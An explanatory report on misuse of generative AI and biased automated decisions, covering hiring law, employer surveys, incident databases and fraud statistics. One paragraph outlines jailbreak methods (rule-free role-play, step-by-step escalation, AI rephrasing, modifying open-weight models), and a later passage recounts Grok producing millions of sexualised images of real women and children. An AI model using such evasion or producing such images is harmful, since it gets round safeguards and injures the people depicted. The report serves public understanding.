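# Misuse and Biased Decisions as Generative AI Becomes Widely Accessible, and the Safeguards Against Them

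## What bias, misuse and automated decisions mean, and how wider access could increase harm

Generative AI is software that produces text, images, sound or code in response to a request. Its most familiar form is the large language model (LLM), which developers train on very large amounts of text and which responds to written instructions called prompts. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, from the American company OpenAI, let anyone with a web browser use LLMs, often for free.

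Wide access raises two concerns. One is misuse, the deliberate use of generative AI to deceive, exploit or harm people, for instance by writing fraudulent emails or faking someone's voice. The other is bias in consequential decisions, meaning those about a person's job, credit, housing, care, schooling or public benefits. Such a decision is automated when software makes it or shapes it through a score, ranking or recommendation, even if a person signs the decision letter.

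### How a chatbot comes to judge people

Suppose the owner of a small hotel has sixty applications for one receptionist's job. The owner pastes the résumés into a chatbot, writes that the hotel needs someone reliable who is good with guests, and asks for the best five. The chatbot returns a ranked list with a sentence of reasons for each name. A benefits officer could similarly paste in a case file and ask for a yes or no, or a landlord could ask for a prospective tenant to be scored out of ten.

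Nobody has built an assessment to produce this list, although it looks like the output of one. An LLM composes its answer piece by piece, each time picking a likely continuation of the prompt and the text so far. It produces a score of "8 out of 10" in the same way as any other phrase in the reply. Nobody has checked the score against records of how past receptionists performed, and the reasons printed beside it may not be what determined the ranking.

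Employers who wanted software to screen applicants used to buy it from a specialist. *Mitigating Bias in Algorithmic Hiring* (Raghavan, Barocas and colleagues, 2019) examined the websites of 18 vendors whose algorithms scored questionnaires, video interviews or games. Eight built at least some of their assessments on the client's own data, and many employed psychologists who specialise in workplace testing. Buying such software took time and involved several people, and at each stage someone could ask what the test predicted, whose data it was built on and whether it disadvantaged one group.

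Even in that process, public evidence of checking was limited. Only five of the 18 vendors published anything about validation, meaning evidence that scores relate to performance in the job, and some of those five only claimed to have done it. Three mentioned the four-fifths rule, a statistical check that this section works through later. The survey covered public websites in April 2019, so some vendors may have done more in private. Still, there were occasions to check, because the developer, who builds the system, knew it was building a hiring test, and the deployer, who uses the system to make decisions, knew it was buying one. In the hotel case, the LLM's developer does not know about the job, and the owner has bought only a general-purpose chatbot.

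Public bodies have also lost some opportunities to review AI tools before adopting them. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees who oversee technology purchasing or governance in seven US cities. They found that cost thresholds, written long ago for goods of all kinds, let staff acquire free or cheap AI tools without the usual scrutiny of government purchasing. These thresholds sensibly spare staff paperwork on small purchases, but price is a poor guide to risk when a free tool can help decide a child welfare case. The sample leaned towards large cities reached through the researchers' personal contacts, so smaller places may differ.

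### Three routes to harm

A model can itself be biased. Its training text includes past prejudices, and it can learn to associate a group with a trait without anyone intending it. The US Justice Department and other agencies, in their *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), listed unrepresentative data and historical bias among the sources of discrimination in automated systems. They added that a system can correlate other data with a protected trait, such as race, sex, age or disability. A first name, a women's college or a postcode may be enough, so deleting the line that gives an applicant's sex does not guarantee that sex has no influence on the result. The hotel owner could write a careful prompt, still receive a skewed list and never find out. Charlotte Burrows, a former chair of the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC),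 the federal agency that enforces job discrimination law, warns that qualified people may lose out for reasons that even the employer cannot explain (Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*).

Careless delegation is a fault in how people use the tool. Criteria such as "good with guests" and "best fit" leave the model to set the standard, and a user who accepts the answer without reading it lets the model make the judgment as well as write the text. That user also gives up human review, in which a person checks an AI recommendation and has the power to change it.

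In the Australian state of Victoria, a child-protection worker entered case details into ChatGPT while drafting a report to the Children's Court about a young child whose parents faced charges over sexual offences. According to the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner's *Investigation into the use of ChatGPT by a Child Protection worker* (2024), the father had reportedly used the child's doll for sexual purposes. The worker's report listed the doll as a strength of the parents' care, under "age-appropriate toys". A legal officer noticed the problems only after the report had gone to the court, but the errors did not change the outcome for the child. At the time, the department had no rules on when staff could use such tools and did not block access to them. Its own review of the worker's unit then found 100 cases in one year with signs of possible ChatGPT use, though a document's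 wording is weaker evidence than a log of what someone typed.

Race, sex and other protected traits played no part in the Victorian case. Careless delegation can produce biased decisions, but also ones that are wrong without being biased.

Deliberate misuse differs from both because the user wants the harm. Developers train their models to refuse certain requests and add filters around them, but people look for ways around these safeguards. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, describes several in *Science & Tech Spotlight* (2025). A user may ask the model to play a character with no rules, approach a forbidden topic in small, innocent-looking steps, or have a second AI system rephrase a request until it succeeds. Criminals can also modify a model directly, which is easiest with an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, run and change.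 GAO concludes that no current generative AI system is immune to attack.

Misuse and biased decisions overlap when an employer tells a chatbot to discard every applicant over 55, but they mostly call for different remedies. Making chatbots better at refusing harmful requests would not help the hotel owner, because that request was ordinary. A training course on writing clear criteria will not deter a fraudster.

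### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Lawyers in the United States divide discrimination into two kinds, and researchers who test AI systems have largely taken over the vocabulary.

Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait. The EEOC (2023) settled a case of this kind with iTutorGroup, three linked companies that hired tutors in the United States to teach English online to students in China. The agency alleged that the companies had programmed their application software to reject women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older, and that this excluded more than 200 qualified people. According to the complaint, as reported by HR Dive, one applicant was rejected immediately after giving her real date of birth, then offered an interview when she reapplied about a day later with the same details but a more recent date of birth. iTutorGroup paid $365,000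 and denied the allegations. The software applied a simple rule and did not use an LLM. The case is clear partly because anyone who read the code could see the age cut-off, whereas a bias inside an LLM is not written as a rule that someone could find in the code.

Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court brought the idea into American employment law in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a pass in a general intelligence test. Both requirements disproportionately excluded Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements still broke the law, as the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel recounts in *Constitutionality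 of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026).

A disparate-impact case now has three steps. The complainant must show that a particular practice causes a disparity. The employer may answer that the practice relates to the job and is consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the complainant can still win by pointing to an equally effective, less harmful alternative that the employer refuses to adopt. The doctrine is in dispute. The Office of Legal Counsel considers the EEOC's guidelines on it unconstitutional, and the EEOC has sent the White House a proposal to rescind them, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

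The employer's answer is the difficult step for anyone who screens applicants with a chatbot. A company that uses a sales aptitude test can compare scores with later sales, but the hotel owner wrote the prompt that morning and so has no results to compare.

### The four-fifths rule

The best-known measure of disparity comes from guidelines that the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted in 1978. It is a group's selection rate, the share of its applicants who succeed, divided by the rate of the group with the highest. Agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact (EEOC, 2024). The rule covers race, sex and ethnic group but not age, so it would not have applied to iTutorGroup's alleged cut-off.

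Take an invented employer with 100 male and 100 female applicants, who advances 50 of the men and 36 of the women. The rates are 50% and 36%, and the ratio is

36 ÷ 50 = 0.72,

which fails. Had 40 women advanced, the ratio would have been exactly 0.8 and the employer would have passed.

Because the rule works with a ratio, the same gap can pass or fail depending on how selective the employer is. Here are two more invented employers, each with a gap of two percentage points:

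| | Higher rate | Lower rate | Gap | Ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient employer | 50% | 48% | 2 points | 0.96 | Passes |
| Selective employer | 8% | 6% | 2 points | 0.75 | Fails |

The ratio equals 1 minus (the gap divided by the higher rate). It drops below 0.8 when the higher rate is less than five times the gap, so a two-percentage-point gap produces a ratio below 0.8 only when the higher rate is under 10%.

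Raghavan and Kim (2024) give a starker example in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*. An employer that hires 2% of white applicants and 1.5% of Black applicants fails the four-fifths rule, while one that hires 90% and 73% passes despite a gap of 17 percentage points. The second employer rejects 27% of Black applicants and 10% of white applicants, a rate nearly three times as high. Comparing rejection rates instead of hiring rates would therefore single out the second employer for investigation.

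The ratio also doesn't account for chance. If a firm hires 3 of 10 men and 2 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.67, which clearly fails the test. If it had hired one more woman and one fewer man, it would have failed in the other direction. Courts therefore tend to look at statistical significance, which measures how often luck alone would produce a gap at least as large. Even for the first invented employer, with 200 applicants, common tests disagree on whether the gap is significant at the usual 5% level. Raghavan and Kim stress that the four-fifths ratio was only a rule of thumb for enforcement agencies. A ratio below 0.8 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a finding of disparate impact.

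Two features of LLM use make the rule even harder to apply. First, the calculation needs a yes or no for each applicant, but a chatbot may return a ranking or a paragraph of impressions that someone weighs later. Second, the hotel owner hires only one receptionist, and no test can find a pattern in one hire, even if ten thousand other owners are using the same model with the same bias. The pattern would show only if someone pooled all the owners' records, and no one holds them all.

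### Why more access could mean more harm

The claim that access raises harm is easiest to examine as a product of four quantities:

total harm = number of uses × chance of harm per use × severity × share that safeguards miss

The chance of harm is the probability that a use would hurt someone if there were no safeguards. The last term is the fraction of those cases that safeguards fail to stop. In the invented figures below, one wrongful rejection counts as one unit of severity.

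| | Few users | Many users |
|---|---|---|
| Uses per year | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Chance of harm per use | 5% | 1% |
| Severity | 1 | 1 |
| Share that safeguards miss | 40% | 50% |
| Harm per use | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Total harm | 200 | 5,000 |

Between the two columns, the model improves a good deal, the safeguards weaken slightly, and harm per use falls by three-quarters. Total harm is still 25 times higher because there are 100 times as many uses. A developer can therefore be right that the error rate is falling while a critic is right that the number of victims is rising.

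The four quantities are interdependent. Cheap access can weaken safeguards, for example when a free tool falls below a city's purchasing threshold, and it can bring in users with less training or worse intentions. Cost matters most for misuse. GAO cites an academic estimate that generative AI could cut the cost of phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to extract passwords or money, by more than 95%. With a cut that large, the same budget would pay for at least twenty times as many attacks.

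Severity varies too much for a single average, so it is better to calculate the product separately for each kind of use and add the results. If one mistaken child-protection report does as much damage as a thousand mistaken shortlists, then a thousand child-protection reports do as much damage as a million shortlists with the same error rate and safeguards.

Hiring software could also reduce bias, since employers were discriminating long before they used algorithms. Raghavan and colleagues cite decades of field studies showing that employers tend to disfavour women and ethnic minorities, and a review that found little improvement over 25 years. Many of the vendors they examined went into business to offer something fairer. But the researchers also warn that an algorithm can fix old inequalities in place and make them look objective, so replacing a human judge doesn't guarantee fairer decisions.

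This argument can be added to the table with one more number, the average harm of a human decision. Suppose that people would have made the extra 990,000 decisions anyway, at an average harm of 0.008 units each. Total harm in the "few users" world is then 200 from AI plus 7,920 from people, or 8,120, and wide access reduces it to 5,000. If human decisions carry only 0.003 units of harm, the starting total is 3,170 and wide access increases it. Wide access leaves total harm unchanged when the average human decision carries a little under 0.005 units. Judging whether wider access does harm therefore requires the error rate of the people the AI displaces as well as that of the AI.

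Misuse offers no comparable saving, since most fraudulent messages replace nothing that anyone needed, so any offsetting benefit has to come from defence. Defenders can use generative AI too, and the countermeasures GAO lists include filters on what users can ask and separate AI systems that detect attacks. But if attackers send twenty times as many messages, and 40% used to get past message filters, defenders must cut that share to 2% just to keep total harm the same.

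## Surveys and usage records: who uses generative AI to judge people

The calculation above multiplies everything else by the number of uses, which has grown quickly. In July 2026 OpenAI announced that it had more than 1 billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). ChatGPT had about 1.2 billion weekly users in December, up from more than 900 million in February, and about one in twelve pays (Faisal, *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide*, 2026). These are OpenAI's own counts.

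Businesses have followed more slowly. The US Census Bureau sends its Business Trends and Outlook Survey to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks and asks whether they used AI in the previous two weeks. The share answering yes rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the data by the consultancy Kent Applied. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) breaks the results down by firm size, averaging six surveys at a time. AI is used by 40.7% of firms with 250 or more employees and 23.3% of those with one to four. The smallest firms use it about as much as firms with 20 to 49 employees, so AI is not confined to companies with a personnel department. The survey counts every kind of AI, including voice recognition, so the share using generative AI may be lower.

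Prices have fallen too. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the cost of running models through fixed sets of science, mathematics and programming questions between April 2024 and November 2025, and found that the price of a given score fell by a factor of five to ten each year. Running the best available model meanwhile became more expensive, by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the newest models are larger and generate more text while reasoning. But someone sorting résumés can use an older or smaller model. In summer 2026 OpenAI cut the price of its cheapest model from $1 to $0.20 per million input tokens (the word fragments companies bill by), according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price*. If a résumé runs to 1,000 tokens, the hotel owner's sixty applications would cost just over one cent to read, down from six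 cents, too little in either case to deter an owner.

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which run only on their developers' servers, by months. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation, put the average lag since January 2026 at four months on an index that combines many benchmarks. Estimates vary with the tests used. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Public questions can leak into training data, which may make open models look closer than they are. Even by the longest estimate, anyone can download a model about as capable as the best one a year earlier. The developer cannot withdraw that copy or see how people use it, so the company records discussed below do not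 cover its uses.

### Surveys of employers

None of these figures separates a manager ranking applicants from a student checking an essay. Surveys of employers come closer. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analyses the most neutral one, a supplement to the Census survey. *The State of AI in HR in 2026* (House, 2026) describes a survey of human resources (HR) staff by SHRM, their American professional body. Commercial polls give much higher numbers. Those in the table come from Resume Builder's *Half of Managers Use AI To Determine Who Gets Promoted and Fired*, CPA Practice Advisor's *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI During the Recruitment Process* and WICPA's *73% of employers say they use AI in hiring decisions, survey finds* (2026).

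| Reported by | Who answered | Sponsor | What counted as a yes | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonney and colleagues | About 117,000 US businesses | US government | AI in any business function | 18% |
| SHRM | More than 1,900 HR professionals | SHRM | AI in recruiting | 27% |
| Resume Builder | 1,342 US managers | Resume Builder, a career site | AI in decisions about direct reports | About 61% |
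| WICPA | US hiring managers | Not named | AI in hiring decisions | 73% |
| CPA Practice Advisor | 1,000 US hiring managers | Resume Genius, a career site | AI during recruitment | Nearly 80% |

The survey figures differ in large part because the surveys count different things. An employer "uses AI in hiring" whether a chatbot drafts its job adverts or software rejects candidates whom nobody has looked at. SHRM (2026) lists writing job postings among the common uses, along with résumé screening and candidate matching, so fewer than 27% of the employers it surveyed may let AI judge applicants.

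The Census supplement puts a similar upper limit on the use of AI in human resources (HR). According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), it covered 15 business functions, including HR. The three most common among AI-using firms were sales and marketing (52%), strategy and business development (45%) and IT (41%). HR was not in the top three, so at most 41% of AI-using firms, or about 7% of all firms, used AI there. That share would include firms that used a chatbot only to write a staff newsletter, not to judge people. However, about nine in ten of the businesses approached did not respond, and those that did may differ from the rest.

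According to WICPA, an accountancy body in Wisconsin, 65% of hiring managers said that AI automatically rejects applicants before a person reviews them. The figure is hard to check because WICPA's summary does not name the poll's sponsor. The statement could also describe either the managers' own companies or hiring in general, so it would be unwise to base policy on it.

Surveys also differ in what they count. The Census Bureau counts each firm once, and most firms are small. Weighting the same answers by employment raises its figure for AI use from 18% to 32%, because large employers use AI more. Polls of managers also give large employers more weight, since a corporation has hundreds of managers and a corner shop may have none. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia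 and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. The executives averaged only an hour and a half of use a week, so many of those firms may use it fairly lightly.

Small changes in survey wording have large effects on the results. The Census Bureau asked about AI used in "producing goods or services" until November 2025, when it switched to "any of its business functions". Garcia Luna (2026) notes in *AI adoption in business grows steadily but unevenly* that the measured share of firms using AI went from about 10% to about 20% within months. In October 2026 the bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with an executive order, and Willison wonders whether that will affect the answers. The problem is widespread. The Federal Reserve (2026) notes that 16 surveys of AI use at work in mid-2024 gave results from about 5% to 40%.

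The polls' commercial sponsors also have an interest in the answer. Resume Builder and Resume Genius both offer résumé-writing tools, and the Resume Genius spokesperson concluded that applicants should match their skills closely to the job posting to get past the first filter. This interest gives the sponsors a reason to ask broad questions and publish the largest number, though it doesn't make the polls false.

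Even a perfect survey of this kind would measure exposure, not harm. If 27% of employers use AI in recruiting, a biased model could reach applicants through those employers, but the figure does not measure the other factors that determine harm.

### Managers with a general chatbot

Despite its sponsor, the Resume Builder poll is worth examining because it asked managers which tools they use. The polling platform Pollfish ran it online in June 2025. Respondents had to be at least 25, have direct reports, have a household income of $75,000 or more, hold at least an associate degree, and work at a company with more than 11 employees. The poll therefore leaves out the smallest businesses, whose owners often do the hiring themselves.

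About 65% of the managers used AI at work, and 94% of those used it for decisions about the people who reported to them, which gives the 61% in the table. Of that 61%, 77% used AI to determine promotions and 64% to determine dismissals, or 47% and 39% of all the managers surveyed. The headline's "half of managers" therefore fits promotions better than dismissals. "Determine" may also overstate AI's role, since some managers may only have used it to help draft a letter.

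When asked which AI tool they relied on most, 53% of the AI users named ChatGPT, 29% Microsoft's Copilot, 16% Google's Gemini and 3% something else. Few, if any, named purpose-built HR software, but the question was about work in general. A company's HR department may well use specialist screening software while its managers consult ChatGPT about their own teams. The same employee could then be assessed with a vendor's tested product when applying for a job and with an untested prompt when considered for promotion. A survey about "AI in HR" alone would not distinguish between the two.

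More than 20% of the managers who used AI on their teams, or about 13% of the whole sample, let it make decisions without human input often or all the time. Nearly all said they would step in if they disagreed with a recommendation, but a manager who has handed over the decision may never read the recommendation closely enough to disagree. About a third (32%) had formal training in the ethical use of AI to manage people, and 24% had none. Even so, 71% were confident that AI could make fair and unbiased decisions about employees.

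### Unapproved use

*Survey of Managers Highlights the Widespread Use and Potential Risks*, the law firm Proskauer's commentary on the Resume Builder poll, suggests that managers may be using AI on personnel matters more than their employers realise. The poll only partly supports this. Most of the managers said that their company encouraged them to use AI in managing people, though many lacked guidance.

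The Census supplement gives better evidence of bottom-up use. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that workers use AI in their tasks at 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms use it in a business function. So at least a fifth of the firms whose workers use AI have not adopted it as firms. The survey goes to employers, who can report only the use they know about. An employee who pastes appraisals into a personal account, whether against the rules or where there are none, has good reason not to tell the employer.

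Official inventories have the same weakness. US federal agencies publish lists of their AI use cases, which can show where an agency uses an approved system for benefits or law enforcement, but not where a caseworker uses a free chatbot account. A city also can't easily list a cheap tool that did not go through its purchasing review. Victoria's child-protection department had to search old files for ChatGPT use. Inventories are therefore most useful for purpose-built systems, and a low count is weak evidence that officials are not using chatbots to assess people.

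AI companies hold records that could fill part of this gap. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports, from aggregated usage data, that both the frequency of use and the variety of tasks have grown. The data cover individual plans, from the free tier to the Pro subscription, but not business accounts, so they would include a landlord on a free account but not an HR team on a company licence. Counting consequential decisions would be difficult even with access to every conversation. A request to compare two candidates might come from a recruiter or from a student doing an exercise, and the chat seldom shows whether anyone acted on the answer.

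### What applicants report

People rarely know what software judged them, so the American Foundation for the Blind's *Harms of AI in Various Contexts* asked job-seekers about any automated test or interview with no human present, whether or not it used AI. Among participants who had applied for jobs in the past two years, 42% (197 people) had completed one. Multiple-choice tests on a computer were the most common kind, followed by video interviews in which a computer asked the questions aloud.

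Disabled and nondisabled applicants were equally likely to face such a step. Their experience of it differed:

| Problem reported | Disabled applicants | Nondisabled applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Not enough time | 10.4% (14 people) | 4.9% (3 people) |
| Had to change something on their computer | 7.4% (10 people) | 1.7% (1 person) |
| Any other trouble | 15.4% (21 people) | 4.9% (3 people) |

The numbers are small, and chance could plausibly account for the gaps in time and in computer changes. The gap in other trouble is borderline. The written answers are more persuasive because they show how the barriers arise. One blind or low-vision participant took an English test with a stern warning against having other applications open, so they closed their screen reader, the software that reads a display aloud, and hired a friend to click the buttons. A physically disabled applicant needed a caregiver's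 help to film a 270-degree view of their face before the interview. Another participant had to reason from images and used ChatGPT to describe them, but the descriptions kept changing.

In each of these cases, the test's format put the disabled applicant at a disadvantage before any scoring began, and a check of the model for bias would miss this disadvantage. The foundation documented these obstacles but did not measure who got the jobs.

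In the same survey, disabled participants were more likely than others to report that an insurer or doctor had denied them treatment or coverage in the past two years (27.7% against 10.8%). Among those who reported a denial, 47% of the disabled participants and 35% of the others suspected or were sure that AI had played a part. The American Foundation for the Blind acknowledges that it cannot tell which denials involved AI, and patients usually can't either. It recommends that hiring portals and health insurers disclose when they use AI and whether an algorithm or a person made the decision, and that people using such systems be able to switch easily to a human.

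## Incident records: what is known about deliberate misuse

Few fraudsters would disclose their fraud in a survey, so evidence of deliberate misuse has to come from victims' complaints, news stories, security agencies and AI companies.

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt to sort such cases. The researchers, from Google DeepMind and two other parts of Google, used a tool that scans millions of news sites, blogs and social media posts, then searched by hand for terms such as "deepfake", a realistic fake image, video or recording. They removed duplicates and irrelevant items, leaving 191 cases, all deliberate, that had come to light between January 2023 and March 2024. Two of the researchers read each report separately, labelled the tactics and discussed disagreements.

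They divided the tactics into two groups. The first exploits a model's abilities, for instance to clone a politician's voice, forge a document or invent a crowd of social media users. The second attacks the model itself, by slipping manipulative instructions into its prompt, removing its restrictions or stealing its training data. Nearly nine in ten cases involved exploitation. The attacks on models were mostly researchers' demonstrations, and only two came from outside research. In one, artists used a tool that spoils their pictures for AI training. The other involved a chatbot that would produce uncensored content.

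A case could involve several tactics, so the percentages below are shares of 249 pairings of a tactic with a goal.

| Apparent goal | Share | Most common tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Influencing public opinion | 27% | Impersonating a real person |
| Selling products or services | 21% | Mass-producing content |
| Scams and fraud | 18% | Impersonating a real person |
| Research and testing | 15% | Manipulating a model's prompt |
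| Harassment | 6% | Sexual images made without consent |

Impersonation was the most common tactic, usually with a cloned voice or a fake video. In one case, a finance worker sent $25 million to fraudsters who posed as several coworkers on a video call. But Marchal and colleagues found that most cases needed very little technical skill and many of the tactics were older than generative AI. In their view, the technology has made these tactics cheaper and more effective, and has enabled people to use them who could not before.

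The ranking partly reflects what journalists find interesting, since a fake photograph of an explosion at the Pentagon is more likely to make the news than a well-written phishing email. The researchers acknowledge that they probably missed covert operations and less visible harm. Cyberattacks account for only 3 of the 249 pairings, but that count is weak evidence of how common they are in 2026.

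### Incident databases

Two public collections have tracked AI incidents for longer. Human editors review submissions to the AI Incident Database, launched in 2020. It recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a rise of 55%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that automatically gathers news stories in several languages. The monitor's monthly count peaked at 435 incidents in January 2026. The human-reviewed records are more reliable, but they lean towards prominent cases and those covered by English-language media.

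Both collections include incidents other than misuse. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) sorts the 148 entries that the AI Incident Database added between May and July 2026. Scams and impersonation account for 27, political influence for 25 and synthetic sexual images for 12. Another 18 involve robotaxis and other machines, and 19 involve failures such as invented citations in court filings.

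The entries also vary enormously in size, but each counts once in the total. In one, scammers asked a Florida couple to pay a vet's bill for their missing puppy, using an AI-generated picture as proof. Another covers an investment scam network that used 15,500 web domains.

The summer figure is more than a third higher than the 108 entries that Atherton reported in February 2026 for the period from November 2025 to January 2026. The increase may partly reflect how entries were found, because reports of fake videos around Kosovo's election led Atherton to search local coverage there and work backwards. Judging by their titles, 15 of the summer's entries concern Kosovo, including 14 of the 25 on political influence. Atherton warns against reading such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) is not an independent check, because it uses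 LLMs to reclassify entries from the same database.

A survey can avoid this dependence on the press. Stanford HAI and the consultancy McKinsey asked business leaders about AI incidents in their organisations. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% reported at least one. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. These figures include accidents as well as misuse, so they don't show whether misuse rose.

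### Fraud complaints

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers online crime reported to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, was the first to separate complaints that refer to AI. It counted 22,364 of these, with losses of $893 million. The center received 1,008,597 complaints in all, with losses of $20.9 billion, according to PPC Land's *AI-linked fraud costs Americans $893 million, FBI reports for 2025*. Complaints that refer to AI therefore made up about 2% of all complaints and 4% of losses. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of the AI-related losses.

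These figures could be too low or too high. Victims cannot report AI that they did not notice. The FBI notes that investment scams of all kinds cost more than $8 billion, and infers that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. But the gap between that total and the losses linked to AI would also appear if most investment scams did not use AI. Some complaints may mention AI only because the fraudster was selling a fictitious AI trading scheme, a type of scam also found in the AI Incident Database.

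With only one year of data, the AI category cannot show a trend. The older categories can, although they do not separate out AI:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing complaints | 298,878 | 193,407 | 191,561 |
| Phishing losses | $19 million | $70 million | $216 million |
| Investment fraud complaints | 39,570 | 47,919 | 72,984 |
| Investment fraud losses | $4.6 billion | $6.6 billion | $8.6 billion |

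Phishing complaints fell by 36% in two years, while losses grew more than elevenfold. If generative AI had only increased the number of phishing messages, complaints should have risen. More convincing messages could explain the pattern, but it could also arise if people stopped reporting messages that did not fool them.

Investment fraud has also grown for reasons other than AI, such as the criminal compounds in Southeast Asia that run large-scale cryptocurrency scams. Total losses from online crime rose by about $4.3 billion in 2025. Even if AI caused all $893 million of the losses that victims linked to it, that would explain only about a fifth of the increase. AI use that victims didn't notice may explain more, but there is no way to tell how much from complaints.

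### Reports from AI companies

The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, the American service for reporting child sexual exploitation. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

Most of the last jump has little to do with misuse. Amazon's AI division sent 1.1 million of the 2025 reports after scanning the data it uses to train models. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, looked at the first 380,000 of these, from early 2025. All of them flagged known images of real victims, which Amazon had found by matching files against a database, and none were AI-generated. Before this came out, news coverage had treated the total for early 2025 as evidence of a surge in AI-generated abuse. Nearly 80% of the reports in that total involved no AI-generated material, according to Techdirt's *Six Months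 Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data*.

Without Amazon's reports, about 400,000 remain for 2025, still six times the total for 2024. But NCMEC's definition is broad and includes chats and other activity in which generative AI played some part. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* counts just over 7,000 reports about users who generated or possessed AI-made abuse material, less than 0.5% of the headline figure. There were also more than 30,000 reports of users trying to generate it. If NCMEC published these two narrower counts each year, they would make a much better series than the headline figure.

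OpenAI sent NCMEC roughly 80 times as many reports in the first half of 2025 as in the same period of 2024, according to MediaPost's *Amazon Finds Child Sex Abuse Material*. Users may have attempted more abuse, but OpenAI also had more users and may have searched more thoroughly.

The same difficulty affects the reports that AI companies publish on accounts they have banned. These reports can describe methods that no victim would see, such as how a group divides its work between a chatbot and other tools. But they are a poor count of misuse, because the company chooses which cases to describe and a larger team of investigators will find more of them. The company also can't follow a fraudster who moves to a rival or to an open-weight model. Lawsuits and news reports make some of these cases public. The AI Incident Database's summer entries include Google's allegation that a group used its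 Gemini model to build phishing sites, and a report that accounts linked to China used ChatGPT in covert campaigns about American AI policy.

### When a rising count means rising misuse

The link between misuse and the records of it can be written as a product:

recorded cases = actual cases × share recognised as involving AI × share reported × share that the record-keeper includes

The AI Incident Database grew by 55% in 2025. Actual cases could have stayed level if each of the three shares had risen by about 16%, since 1.16 × 1.16 × 1.16 is roughly 1.56. Such increases are plausible because journalists and the public are paying more attention to AI. Even if actual cases did rise by 55%, the rate per use would have fallen if AI use grew faster. A convincing time series needs a fixed definition, a consistent detection method, and a period too short for habits to change.

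Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, where users can ask it to alter a photograph and it posts the result. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress real women and children or put them in bikinis. Interest surged on 31 December, when Musk posted a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) used data from an analytics company to count the images Grok posted. There were 311,762 in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine.

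The three *New York Times* journalists used one AI model to find images of women and another to find sexual content, then checked a selection by hand. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, and AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026) give separate estimates that use different definitions.

| Analysis | Images examined | What counted | Share |
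|---|---|---|---|
| Conger and colleagues | 525,000 | Sexualised images of women | At least 41% |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 20,000 | Sexualised images of anyone, including people in swimwear | 65% |
| AI Forensics | More than 20,000 | Anyone in minimal attire | 53% |

The lowest share still implies 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Nobody measured the share for the previous nine days, but even if all 311,762 images from that period had been sexualised pictures of women, the number would still have grown nearly sixfold. Both counts cover the same account and come from the same data supplier, and the two periods are only days apart, so changes in reporting cannot explain the difference.

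Easy access appears to have contributed to the surge. Tools for making such images already existed, but Grok gave a huge audience one that was free and easy to use. On 8 January X limited image creation to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. Musk's post and the publicity that followed also drove the surge. The later fall may overstate the drop in misuse, because people could still make sexual images privately in Grok's app and on its website. The figures count images, not victims. One person may appear in hundreds of them, and some users may have been altering pictures of themselves.

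The evidence on cyberattacks is more recent and much less exact. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software designed to test an organisation's own defences, in which AI agents search for weaknesses and try to exploit them. The NCSC linked the falling cost of attacks to cheap open models and to illicit resellers of access to closed ones. The weaknesses were familiar, and ordinary security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks the NCSC had seen.

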